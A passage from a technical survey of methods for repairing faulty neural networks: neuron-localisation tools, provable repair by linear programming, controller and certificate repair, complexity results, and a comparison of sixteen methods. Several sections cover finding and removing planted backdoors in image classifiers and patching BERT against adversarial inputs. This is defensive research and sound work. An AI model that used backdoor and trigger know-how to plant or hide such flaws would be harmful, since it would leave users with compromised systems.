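Arachne raised accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but it corrected about 90 cat images and caused about 51 dog images to be misclassified. It therefore mostly moved the boundary between the two categories. Retraining produced a larger net gain but disturbed nearly every category. Which is better depends on whether the user cares more about total accuracy or about keeping existing behaviour. On a clothing classifier, Arachne introduced more errors than it corrected (89 against 67).

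Small losses also add up over repeated repairs. Sohn and colleagues tried to fix 20 mistakes one after another in a fully trained network and succeeded with 15. Accuracy on other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%. They present Arachne as a temporary patch until engineers can retrain the network.

Later methods build on these two. *FairFLRep* (2025) applies Arachne's two scores to unfair decisions. NeuRecoverLite, the subject of *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), is designed to limit regressions by picking weights that matter for failing inputs but not for passing ones. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) describes a successor to CARE that examines what the network's decision would have been if a neuron had behaved differently.

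### A Shapley-guided method

CARE tests neurons one at a time, which can mislead when several have the same effect. Suppose either of two neurons can activate a backdoor, adding 10 to the score for the attacker's label whether one or both are active. On triggered images, switching off just one neuron leaves that score unchanged, although the two together are entirely responsible for the backdoor.

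Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this by averaging each neuron's contribution over every possible order of adding the neurons. In this example, whichever neuron comes first contributes 10 and the other contributes 0, so each gets a value of 5. The number of orders grows very quickly as neurons are added, so practical methods approximate the values.

In April 2026, Sun, Chen and colleagues introduced SHARPEN, a search-based repair method tried on all three kinds of defect, in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*. It ranks layers first, then neurons within the most suspicious layers. Its search learns which weights tend to need changing together, rather than using a particle swarm.

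They also ran CARE on their own backdoored networks. On VGG16, a large image classifier, CARE took more than nine hours for localisation alone, and attack success then fell by less than 2% for each of three kinds of trigger. SHARPEN took about three minutes in total and cut attack success by between 87% and 99.8%, though in one case accuracy fell by 11.3%. On a smaller network, CARE cut attack success by about 98%, nearly matching SHARPEN, but lost more accuracy on two of the three triggers. Researchers promoting a rival method may not have got the best out of CARE, but its tiny effect on VGG16 suggests that it does not scale well.

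To find the neurons behind a backdoor, SHARPEN compares the Shapley values in the faulty network with those in a clean copy from before the attack. This is a practical problem because a defender who still has a clean copy could go back to using it instead of repairing the faulty network.

### Does a strong effect show where the fault is?

Sun and colleagues tested CARE's localisation by running the same search on other neurons: an equal number chosen at random, an equal number chosen by gradient (how sensitive the output is to each neuron), and all of them within the same time limit. The averages from their results are:

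| Neurons adjusted | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs | Backdoor success removed | Safety violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE's choice | 61.9% | 1.5 points | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Random | 73.7% | 11.8 points | 6.4% | 24.4% |
| By gradient | 73.6% | 17.8 points | 27.4% | 35.7% |
| All | 67.8% | 20.1 points | 36.2% | 74.2% |

For backdoors and safety, the choice of neurons clearly matters. For fairness, changing randomly chosen neurons removed more of the defect than changing the ones CARE chose, but lost about eight times as much accuracy. A network can become fairer by becoming less accurate, since one that gives everybody the same answer is perfectly fair. The fairness results therefore suggest that CARE found neurons it could change with little damage, but they are weak evidence that the unfairness was located in those neurons.

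SHARPEN's tests show a similar split. Adjusting the top-ranked neurons cut the success of one backdoor by 99.1%, while adjusting random neurons cut it by only 0.5%. But adjusting random neurons cut racial unfairness by 36%, and adjusting even the lowest-ranked neurons cut it by 17%.

CARE can also give a healthy neuron a high score, because it scores neurons for a backdoor by their effect on the attacker's label. If that label is "speed limit", a neuron that responds to genuine speed-limit signs also raises the network's output for it. Changing that neuron might weaken the backdoor but also make the network worse at recognising genuine signs.

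Research on language models raises a more serious doubt. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a model with 1,024 attention heads, components that pass information between words. Earlier work had picked out 16 heads that seemed to control truthfulness, and a simple edit worked far better on them than on random heads. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, random heads did about as well. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone matched fine-tuning the whole model. The 16 heads had stood out because the original edit was weak. CARE's comparison with random neurons could have the same flaw, because a better search might have found good repairs at those neurons too.

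In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result for stored facts. They measured how much each layer of a language model contributed to recalling 652 facts, then edited the facts at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the measured contributions raised this only to 94.8%. Some layers are easier to edit than others, regardless of where a fact seems to be stored.

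Researchers can check localisation directly when they already know which neurons are defective. In *BDefects4NN*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) built 1,654 networks with backdoors planted in known neurons and tried six ways of finding them, not including CARE's. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the six averaged 17.64%. Pruning or fine-tuning the suspected neurons lowered attack success by only about 40% on average.

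There may often be no single right answer to what is wrong with a network. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, compared four tools that look for faults in a network's design and training settings. Measured against the known fix for each network, the tools found at most 31% of the faults on average, and at most 23% of what they reported was correct. When the researchers also accepted other changes that worked at least as well, the best tool's figures rose to 61% and 41%. Sohn and colleagues ask whether a network can contain a fault at all, since nobody wrote the misbehaviour into it.

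An engineer can still use localisation to speed up the search, and judge the repaired network by its behaviour. But a neuron's high ranking is no reason to expect the repair to work on untested inputs, so the engineer needs more testing or a proof to show that it does.

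## Repair with a mathematical guarantee

CARE, Arachne and SHARPEN search for better weights, and the engineer then has to test whether the repair worked. Provable repair expresses the requirement as mathematical constraints on the weights and solves for weights that satisfy them, so a successful repair comes with a proof. The proof covers only the inputs the engineer listed, and even a network with two ReLUs shows how much that leaves out.

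### Repair as a linear program

Take a network with one input and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

*y* rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger *x*. Suppose *y* must be at most 0.5 at *x* = 3.

At *x* = 3 the two ReLUs output 3 and 2. If the engineer changes only the output weights, *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1, the ReLUs still output 3 and 2, so the requirement becomes

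$$3w_1 + 2w_2 \le 0.5.$$

Finding the smallest change that satisfies a list of linear inequalities like this one is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with thousands of unknowns. Here, the size of a repair is the sum of the absolute changes to the weights. Changing *w*₁ moves *y* by three times the change, while changing *w*₂ moves it by only twice the change, so the smallest repair lowers *w*₁ to 5/6 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged.

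At *x* = 10 the ReLUs output 10 and 9, and the same repair moves *y* from 1 to about −0.67. The engineer can protect this input with a second constraint, *y* ≥ 0.9 at *x* = 10, or 10*w*₁ + 9*w*₂ ≥ 0.9. The smallest repair is then *w*₁ ≈ 0.386 and *w*₂ ≈ −0.329, a total change nearly eight times as large. It satisfies both constraints but damages a third input:

| Input | Original *y* | First repair | Second repair |
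|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| *x* = 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x* = 10 | 1 | −0.67 | 0.9 |

The repair cannot also protect *x* = 1, because the two constraints together force *w*₁ to be at most 0.386, and *y* at *x* = 1 equals *w*₁. If the engineer added *y* ≥ 0.9 at *x* = 1, the solver would report that no solution exists, which proves that no values of these two weights satisfy all three constraints. Fine-tuning cannot prove this, because a failed run might have succeeded with different settings.

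### Changing an inner layer

The output weights are easy to repair because no ReLU comes after them. Suppose the engineer instead changes a weight *v* inside the second ReLU, so that *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*vx* − 1). At *x* = 0.5, this ReLU outputs zero until *v* reaches 2, and beyond that *y* decreases as *v* increases. The graph of *y* against *v* therefore bends at *v* = 2, and a single linear inequality can't describe it. In a deep network, changing one weight can switch many later ReLUs on or off, in a different pattern for each input.

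Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the bends by running two copies of the network. Their method is called PRDNN. The first copy keeps the original weights, and its only job is to determine which ReLUs are on. The second copy has the repaired weights and calculates the output, but it takes its on/off pattern from the first. At *x* = 3 the original second ReLU is on, so the second copy calculates

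$$y = 3 - (3v - 1) = 4 - 3v$$

whatever *v* is. This is a straight line, and *v* = 7/6 brings *y* down to 0.5.

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the same thing happens in a network of any depth, as long as the repair changes only one layer of the second copy. (If it changed two, the unknown weights would multiply each other.) For a finite list of inputs, PRDNN therefore finds the smallest change to the chosen layer or proves that the layer has no repair. It runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. For smooth activation functions, PRDNN replaces the curve with its tangent line at the original value, and the guarantee still holds.

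The result is no longer an ordinary network, and its output can jump. In the example, the second ReLU activates at *x* = 1, where its repaired value is already 1/6, so *y* drops abruptly from 1 to 5/6.

### From points to regions

PRDNN can also repair infinitely many inputs at once. Wherever the on/off pattern stays the same, the output is a linear function of the input, so its highest and lowest values lie at the region's corners. Because the repair never alters the pattern, PRDNN can list all the corners in advance and repair them as individual points.

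Suppose *y* must be at most 0.5 for every *x* from 0.5 to 3. The pattern changes only at *x* = 1, so checking *x* = 0.5, 1 and 3 is enough. Lowering *w*₁ to 0.5 gives *y* = 0.25, 0.5 and −0.5 at these points. Between neighbouring points, *y* stays between their values, so it never exceeds 0.5.

The difficulty is the number of corners, which can grow exponentially. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired regions only along lines and flat two-dimensional slices:

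| Network | Parameters | What the repair guarantees | Time | Accuracy lost on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet image classifier, nine classes | 727,626 | 752 deceptive photographs | 8.5 minutes | 5.3 points |
| Handwritten digits | 88,010 | Every amount of fog on 100 images | 18 seconds or 11 minutes, by layer | 5.9 or 2.4 points |
| ACAS Xu | 13,350 | Property 8 on ten flat slices | 21 seconds | None on 5,466 inputs |

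On the photographs, fine-tuning lost 13 to 15 points and took between 82 and 153 minutes. The comparison flatters PRDNN somewhat, because the 5.3 points belong to whichever layer turned out to lose least. Trying all ten layers one after another took over four hours. (Seven had a repair, two provably had none, and one ran out of time.)

The digit experiment shows that a guarantee for some inputs may reveal little about accuracy on similar ones. PRDNN raised accuracy on 10,000 foggy test images by 43 or 46 points, depending on the layer. Fine-tuning at the better of two settings raised it by 60 points in under two seconds, but lowered accuracy on clear images by 3.2 points. The worse setting lowered accuracy on clear images by 31 points. Fine-tuning can therefore generalise better than a provable repair, but it requires finding the right settings and gives no guarantee for amounts of fog between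 those sampled.

For ACAS Xu, Sotoudeh and Thakur first had to strengthen property 8, which allows either of two advisories, because a linear program can't express "or". At each corner, they required whichever of the two the network already ranked higher. The repair then held everywhere on the ten slices. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other counterexamples, but the repaired network still violates property 8 on the remaining 290. The property covers a five-dimensional region, and the ten flat slices make up none of its volume.

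### Keeping the network ordinary, or adding a patch

Two later methods kept the linear programming and dropped the second copy. REASSURE (Fu and Li, 2022) leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network for each faulty region. The patches can be very local, but they change the network's design. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues tried REASSURE on a network for adaptive cruise control. The patches altered only 1.2% of the network's behaviour and added 2,350 parameters, but the verifier could not handle the patched design, so it could not confirm that the repair had made the car safe.

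APRNN, which Tao and colleagues published in 2023, keeps a single ordinary network, so the repaired network runs on the same software as before and the usual verifiers can check it. The method adds constraints that stop the ReLUs from switching within the region under repair. In the example above, the constraint 3*v* − 1 ≥ 0 would keep the second ReLU on at *x* = 3. These constraints rule out some repairs that would otherwise work. APRNN also still has to list the region's corners, and a box in 16 dimensions has 65,536. Ma and colleagues report that repairing such a box with APRNN produced a linear program with over a billion coefficients, which took more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory to solve.

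### Working backwards from the right answer

Ma and colleagues suspect that earlier provable methods do unnecessary damage because they change the last few layers, which every decision depends on. Their method, ProRepair (late 2025), changes the early layers instead. It first looks for the values that the later layers would have to receive to give the right output. The set of all such values is called the preimage.

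In the small network, the output layer calculates *h*₁ − *h*₂ from the two ReLU outputs, so the preimage of "*y* at most 0.5" is the set of pairs with *h*₁ − *h*₂ ≤ 0.5. In a large network the preimage has a very complicated shape, so ProRepair looks for a simple box inside it. In this example, one such box has *h*₁ between 2.4 and 2.6 and *h*₂ between 2.1 and 2.3. ProRepair then leaves the output layer unchanged and adjusts the early layers until the faulty input, which produced the pair (3, 2) before the repair, produces a pair inside the box.

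A verifier calculates bounds for a whole region of inputs after each round of repair, much as in the ACAS Xu proofs. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, ProRepair splits the region along one input and repairs the pieces. It does not need to list corners or keep the ReLUs from switching.

In one set of tests, ProRepair repaired all 36 cases of a violated safety property, while the best earlier method repaired 8. It also handled regions with 18 times as many dimensions. On single inputs, it was 5 to 2,000 times as fast as earlier provable methods. The experiments used 76 models in total. The verifier limits how far the method can scale, and Ma and colleagues estimate that verifiers of this type can handle up to around 100,000 neurons. A failed repair is also less informative than with PRDNN, since it may mean only that the bounds were too loose or the search went wrong.

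### A transformer for text

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied guaranteed repair to two language networks, BERT and DistilBERT, which have about 110 million and 66 million parameters. Both are transformers, like the networks behind chat assistants, but they are far smaller and sort text into categories instead of writing it. The two tasks were telling positive reviews from negative ones and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The repairs targeted errors on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has reworded without changing their meaning.

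WARP changes one layer of 768 × 768 weights, just before the output layer. A ReLU or a similar curve follows that layer, so changing the weights has a nonlinear effect. WARP approximates each curve by its tangent and solves for the change with the smallest sum of squares. It then recalculates the tangents at the new weights and repeats, which took four to six rounds in these experiments. The constraints also cover a set of "remain" inputs whose answers should stay the same, like *x* = 10 in the small example.

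| Network and task | Inputs repaired | Accuracy on new attacks | Ordinary inputs broken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, reviews | 108 | 22.3% → 69.0% | 8.6% | 33 s |
| BERT, reviews | 105 | 23.2% → 64.7% | 7.3% | 77 s |
| DistilBERT, sentence pairs | 47 | 37.4% → 44.1% | 16.2% | 9 s |
| BERT, sentence pairs | 50 | 39.3% → 47.9% | 13.8% | 15 s |

The fourth column is a negative flip rate. Hsu and colleagues tested ordinary inputs that the network had classified correctly immediately before the repair, so every mistake afterwards is a regression. A rate of 7% to 16% is high for a repair that corrected about a hundred inputs or fewer, although accuracy on new attacks also rose, by more than 40 points on reviews.

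The remain set limits how much the repair damages accuracy on ordinary reviews. With 800 remain inputs, the repaired DistilBERT was right on 91.4% of ordinary reviews. With none, the repair still corrected the repair set, but the model was right on only 0.8% of ordinary reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. Increasing the remain set to 2,400 inputs raised accuracy on ordinary reviews to 95.8% but lowered accuracy on new attacks to 64.3%.

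WARP offers three guarantees, and they differ in strength:

- Every repaired input gets the right answer by a set margin. WARP stops only when the actual network achieves this, so anyone can confirm it by running the network.
- Every remain input keeps its answer by a smaller margin. This one depends on the tangent approximation. On reviews, 2 of DistilBERT's 800 remain inputs and 14 of BERT's fell short of the margin, though all kept the right answer.
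- Small disturbances around each repaired input can't change the answer. The proof is sound but very cautious. On DistilBERT, random disturbances typically had to be 25 times the guaranteed size before any answer flipped, and on BERT 250 to 400 times. Real attacks on the review network typically lay about 37 times as far away as the guarantee reaches, so it says nothing about them.

### Controllers that act again and again

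A network that steers a vehicle makes a series of decisions, and the one that causes a crash may come well before it. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is still travelling at full speed 30 metres from the obstacle, every available action leads to a collision, so the repair has to change an earlier decision.

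Kresse and colleagues developed a method for this, called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide all possible situations into a finite number of cells and take one action per cell. They trained theirs in a form that converts exactly into a digital circuit. The repair goes as follows:

1. Starting from all permitted initial states, calculate every state the system could reach after one step, two steps and so on, rounding outwards so as to miss none.
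2. If some of these states lead to a collision, try other actions there.
3. If no action helps, go back a step and look for a safe sequence of two actions, then three, and so on.
4. Pick one action per cell that makes all these corrections work together, and resume the verification from the earliest step affected.

Any controller that ReachECO returns is safe from every initial state, either for a stated number of steps or indefinitely. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends. They also prove that it finds a safe controller if one exists among the actions it tries, provided that the outward rounding isn't too coarse and the solver doesn't run out of time. If the procedure fails, it returns "unknown". These guarantees all assume that the equations for how the vehicle moves are right.

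On adaptive cruise control, ReachECO repaired and verified five controllers in about 2 seconds each when given the states in which a collision is unavoidable. Without that information, it took about 19 seconds and tried only full braking as a correction. Fine-tuning with the same information did not make any controller fully safe, even in simulation. On a spacecraft-docking task, ReachECO took between 15 minutes and 1.1 hours for each of three controllers. The worst one needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, which implies more than 330 million cells.

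The third task, steering a car around two obstacles, shows how verification and testing can give different results. The original controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not rule one out. The controller passed verification after ReachECO changed 39 cells, some of which hardly ever came up in the simulations. Those cells may have posed a rare danger that testing missed, or the rounding may have caused a false alarm. Kresse and colleagues can't tell which, but the repair took only 42 seconds either way.

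### Repairing the proof instead of the controller

A controller can be safe until its surroundings change. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, by Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), addresses the case where a lasting new obstacle appears, such as one on a mine route. The controller may already avoid the obstacle, but the existing safety proof doesn't cover it.

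That proof is a barrier certificate, a function *B* that gives every state a number. It is zero or less on all initial states and positive on all unsafe ones. It also satisfies

$$B(\text{next state}) \le \lambda\, B(\text{current state}), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

on every safe state. A system that starts at zero or below therefore stays there, and never reaches an unsafe state. In this work *B* is itself a neural network.

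The repair method encloses the obstacle in a box and builds a new certificate for the box alone. It reuses the inner layers of an earlier certificate and finds new output weights by linear programming, as in the first example of this section. The constraints must hold at infinitely many states, but the solver checks them only at grid points, with a safety margin. For example, if a quantity changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, then a value of −0.02 or less at every grid point guarantees that the quantity is zero or less everywhere.

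If no output weights work, the method also adjusts the controller inside the box. If that fails, it retrains both there. Finally, it checks that the old and new certificates agree where the system enters and leaves the box.

Lv and colleagues tested four small simulated systems, including a pendulum, with five new obstacles each. Repairs for the first obstacle took between 50 and 932 seconds. Later repairs took 11 to 86 seconds, mostly because it was enough to change the latest certificate's output weights. Retraining everything took at least 18 minutes for the first obstacle on three of the systems, and did not finish within two hours in the other cases. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers had lost an average of 16.2% of their performance score.

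Even 11 seconds is a long time for a moving vehicle. Until the repair is finished, the vehicle has no valid proof of safety, so it needs another way to stay safe, such as stopping. The grid also hinders wider use, because with 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion.

### How hard repair is in principle

All these methods restrict the problem to one layer, a few slices or a small number of variables. In September 2026, Wurm examined the problem without such restrictions.

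Ordinary verification means checking whether a property holds for every input in a set. Repair means determining whether some choice of weights makes the property hold for every input. Looking for a backdoor has the same form, since it means determining whether some trigger gives every image carrying it the attacker's label. Problems of this form are probably harder than ordinary verification because even a correct guess is difficult to check. In repair, for example, the network still has to be verified after the right weights have been guessed.

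In the table below, a problem "in" a class is no harder than the hardest problems in that class, and a "complete" problem is exactly as hard as them. Σ₂ᴾ is the class of two-part questions one level above verification. The class ∃∀ℝ contains two-part questions about polynomials over the real numbers.

| Question about a ReLU network | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Does every input satisfy the property? | co-NP-complete | – |
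| Is there a trigger made from a fixed list of pixel values? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | – |
| Is there a trigger with any real pixel values? | In Σ₂ᴾ | Whether it is complete |
| Is there a repair with weights from a fixed list? | In Σ₂ᴾ | Complete (conjectured) |
| Is there a repair with any real weights? | In ∃∀ℝ | Complete (conjectured) |

The result on triggers means that no scanner can find every backdoor with a manageable (polynomial) number of calls to a verifier, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong. Wurm also suggests why searches like *Neural Cleanse* raise some false alarms. These searches let pixels take any value, including in-between values that no real trigger could have. He constructs a clean network that looks backdoored only because of those in-between values.

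The table gives upper limits on how hard repair is, and a lower limit follows from the definition. Wurm allows a repair to change at most *k* weights. When *k* = 0, the question is whether the existing network satisfies the property, which is verification. Repair is therefore at least as hard as verification, and the claim that it is harder remains a conjecture.

Real-valued weights put repair in a different complexity class because unknown weights in successive layers multiply each other. Wurm proves that, because of this, a related problem is also very hard (complete for ∃ℝ, the version of ∃∀ℝ with only the "exists" part), namely deciding whether small errors in the stored weights could make a network unsafe. This holds even for networks with no ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed.

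PRDNN's polynomial-time result is consistent with this because PRDNN repairs a finite list of points, in one layer, with the on/off pattern fixed. Its unknown weights therefore never multiply each other, and it has no infinite set of inputs to check.

Repair tools usually search over real numbers, but a computer stores each weight with limited precision. A minimal repair meets the constraints with no margin, so rounding its weights can violate them. With the weights rounded to 0.386 and −0.329, as printed above, the second repair of the small network gives *y* = 0.899 at *x* = 10, below the required 0.9. An engineer can avoid this by giving the solver slightly stricter constraints than the requirement and then verifying the network with its weights as stored.

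## Sixteen repair methods compared on the same models

Most of the results for CARE, PRDNN and the other repair methods come from the researchers who invented them, each working on networks of their own choice, so the methods are hard to compare. *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers about testing neural networks that keep changing. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, the interviews showed that industry has not adopted repair methods because developers don't trust the published results, since test conditions differ from paper to paper. Developers also worry that a method will correct mistakes but worsen something else they need.

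The follow-up study, presented in April 2026, tested sixteen repair methods on the same five image classifiers and measured their side effects.

### Methods, networks and measures

The researchers began with 36 published methods. They dropped one because of its age and 19 because they could not reproduce them or adapt them to new networks. The other sixteen form three groups:

- Six whole-model methods retrain or fine-tune the network and may change any weight. HUDD, for example, sorts the failures into clusters and retrains on images that resemble typical members of each cluster. Editable Training changes the training objective so that later corrections do less damage.
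- Two layer methods change or extend one part of the network with the help of a verifier or a linear program. One of them is REASSURE, which adds patch networks.
- Eight neuron methods look for suspicious neurons and adjust only their weights. CARE and Arachne are in this group.

| Images | Network | Layers | Accuracy before repair | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet5 | 8 | 97.90% | 5,000 |
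| Faces | FaceNet | 11 | 90.33% | 1,976 |
| Objects | VGG16 | 42 | 86.22% | 5,000 |
| Objects, some without colour | ResNet18 | 69 | 65.54% | 10,000 |
| Objects, 1,000 classes | DenseNet121 | 249 | 71.70% | 25,000 |

Some earlier researchers repaired networks using test images, which inflates the results. In this comparison, methods that needed extra images used a separate repair set, and the researchers used a third set to choose the best version of each repaired network. They ran every repair three times.

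The repair rate is the share of the inputs the original network got wrong that the repaired network gets right. The researchers also measured accuracy, the negative flip rate, robustness to adversarial examples and fairness.

Sixteen methods and five networks make 80 combinations, of which 63 produced usable results. In ten of the others the method did not suit the network or the data, and in two it failed to run. In the remaining five it lowered accuracy by more than 10%, and the researchers excluded the result.

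### What the averages leave out

| Group | Mistakes corrected | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Layer | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

Whole-model methods corrected about twice as many mistakes as the others and were the only group to raise average accuracy. Layer methods caused the fewest regressions, although their averages are based on only six results.

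The exclusions make the whole-model group's results look better, because all five ruined networks came from that group. If each had counted as a loss of exactly 10%, the group's average change in accuracy would have been about −1.5%, the worst of the three groups. An engineer would notice that a network had been ruined and discard it, so the published average is a fair guide to what a successful repair achieves, but not to what happens when someone tries one of these methods on a new network.

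Only 11 of the 63 repairs corrected more than 5% of the mistakes without lowering accuracy, and ten of those used whole-model methods. (The summary figures contain small slips. The detailed results give averages of about 17.8% and +0.30% for the whole-model group, and 12 such repairs instead of 11, but the ranking stays the same.)

### Over a third of the mistakes corrected, and no gain

On the 69-layer network, Editable Training corrected 36.49% of the mistakes and had a negative flip rate of 12.39%. The first percentage is a share of the mistakes and the second is a share of all test images, so these figures do not mean that the method corrected three times as many predictions as it broke.

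The original network misclassified 3,446 of the 10,000 test images. Editable Training corrected about 1,257 of these but made the network misclassify about 1,239 others, nearly a fifth of the images it had got right. The repair therefore changed whether the network was right on about a quarter of all images, yet accuracy barely changed, going from 65.54% to 65.48%. These counts imply a gain of 18 images, whereas the accuracy figures show a loss of six, so one of the published numbers must be slightly off.

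The paper's printed formula for the repair rate divides by the total number of test images. This must be a mistake, because it would mean that Editable Training corrected 3,649 images, more than the network had got wrong.

If *A* is the accuracy before repair, *R* the repair rate and *NFR* the negative flip rate, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = R\,(1-A) - NFR.$$

The more accurate a network is, the fewer regressions it takes to cancel the gain from a repair. Correcting 10% of the digit network's mistakes fixes about 10 of 5,000 images, so 11 regressions are enough to cancel the gain. Apricot, a whole-model method, corrected over 70% of the digit network's 105 mistakes and caused only about 20 regressions.

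A repair that breaks as much as it fixes can leave users worse off. A doctor who works with a diagnostic network learns which cases it tends to get wrong and double-checks them. After such a repair, the network may be just as accurate overall but wrong on cases where the doctor has learned to trust it.

In general, the methods that changed the network most corrected the most mistakes and caused the most regressions. At the other extreme, a neuron method called GenMuNN caused no regressions and corrected nothing on four of the five networks.

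### Robustness and fairness

The researchers measured robustness by attacking each repaired network with adversarial examples. On digits, about 80% of attacks succeeded before repair. Apricot cut this to 23% and Editable Training to 16%, although neither method is designed to improve robustness. HUDD raised the 69-layer network's accuracy by about 5% but made every network it repaired easier to attack, possibly because it concentrates on a small number of failing images.

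The researchers measured fairness by averaging the differences between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. They had suitable data for only two networks. The groups were racial for the face network and colour versus greyscale images for the 69-layer network, where colour stood in for a protected attribute.

INNER, a neuron method, improved fairness the most. It cut the average difference from about 0.020 to 0.013 on faces and from about 0.32 to 0.29 on the 69-layer network. But the digit network it repaired had an attack success rate of 99.7%. 3M-DNN, a layer method, worsened fairness the most, increasing the difference by 44%. Testing only accuracy would have missed all of these changes.

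No method ranked in the top group on every measure, so the choice depends on what the network is for. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners for *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, and some put speed ahead of correctness for real-time applications. The paper warns researchers not to improve one quality at the expense of another that practitioners need more.

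### Larger networks and longer waits

Arachne's repair rate was 12.7% on the digit network, 5.4% on the 42-layer one, 4.3% on the 69-layer one and 0.34% on the 249-layer one. On the 249-layer network it corrected about 24 of more than 7,000 mistakes, but accuracy fell slightly, so it must have introduced more mistakes than it corrected. CARE ran for 65 hours on the same network without changing its accuracy. Apricot, which did very well on the digit network, corrected only 2.6% of the 69-layer network's mistakes and ruined the largest network.

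The researchers conclude that current methods suit small networks better than large ones. That seems right as practical advice, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because each network had a different set of images. Telling 1,000 kinds of object apart is harder than reading digits, and a small network might be just as hard to repair if it had the same task. HUDD and two fine-tuning methods, FSGMix and DeepRepair, worked best on the largest network, and the researchers recommend the two fine-tuning methods for large models.

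Running times varied widely. On the 69-layer network, 3M-DNN took 47 seconds, Arachne about a minute and Editable Training 323 hours. Apricot took between 14 and 227 hours because it trains 20 extra networks to work out which way to adjust the weights.

### Keeping the old network as a second opinion

One way to limit regressions is to run the old and new networks together. The simplest version averages their confidence in each answer. Suppose the old network gives the right answer a confidence of 70%, and the repaired one gives it 45% and a wrong answer 55%. The average for the right answer is 57.5%, so the pair avoids the regression.

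*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* tests five ways of combining networks on five of the repairs. It gives details for Apricot's repair of the face network, where combining networks reduced regressions, unfairness and attack success while keeping accuracy fairly high. The paper reports similar trends for the other four repairs, but notes that combining networks reduces the side effects without explaining their cause. This approach also requires running two networks on every input.

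Averaging can also cancel corrections. If the old network is 60% confident in a wrong answer and the new one is 55% confident in the right one, the wrong answer wins. This would be a serious problem with a backdoor, because the old network tends to be very confident when the trigger is present. The network that classified a stop sign with a Post-it note as a speed limit sign was 95% confident, so its answer would win even if the repaired network were 80% confident in "stop".

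### How far the results extend

All five networks classify images, and every defect in the comparison is an ordinary wrong answer. The researchers left out safety violations, backdoors and unfair decisions as repair targets because each would need its own tests. This puts CARE, which was designed for those defects, at a disadvantage, and the whole-model group's lead may not carry over to them. For example, fine-tuning on clean images barely weakened the backdoor in the German traffic-sign network, whereas pruning selected neurons disabled it.

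Results also depend on how narrow the target is. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) repaired vision transformers, targeting one type of mistake at a time, such as confusing one class with another. It uses Arachne's two scores for each weight, but gives more importance to weights attached to neurons that are strongly active on the mistakes and whose activity varies differently on the mistakes than on correct answers. It corrected 74.7% of the targeted mistakes on average, compared with 17.1% for Arachne. These figures are not comparable with whole-network repair rates of 7% or 15%, which cover every kind of mistake at once. Each of the 18 tests had only 8 to 42 unseen mistakes to correct, and settings that repaired more images also tended to break more.

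Very small edits can work when the defect is small. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) planted flaws in 18 networks that decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan needs a physicist's attention. Each network had 433 parameters. They gave the weights and the clinic's rules to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which had no data and could not run code. It identified the broken rule in 16 of the networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three parameters. Fine-tuning repaired all 18 but changed nearly every parameter.

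Most of these flaws were easy to locate because they showed up in single neurons, and a simple statistic also found them. The language model was less reliable elsewhere: it found only one of three hidden triggers, and it recognized only two of five healthy networks as healthy without the researchers pressing it for a verdict. Checking the networks' decisions against the written rules exposed every flaw, but this check is possible only when someone can write the rules as code.

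Results vary so much between networks that a developer would benefit from knowing in advance whether a repair is likely to work. *Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes statistical models that predict what a repair method will fix and what it will break. A developer could use the predictions to choose a method or decide not to repair the network.

### Fujitsu's attempt at repair without regressions

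Some of Fujitsu's customers expect a repaired network to behave like repaired software, with the bug gone and everything else intact. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* describes an attempt to do this on a classifier of car images for security applications, using 10,186 images in seven classes. The team used NeuRecoverLite, a neuron method, because the full version, NeuRecover, compares the network with earlier versions from training, which nobody had kept.

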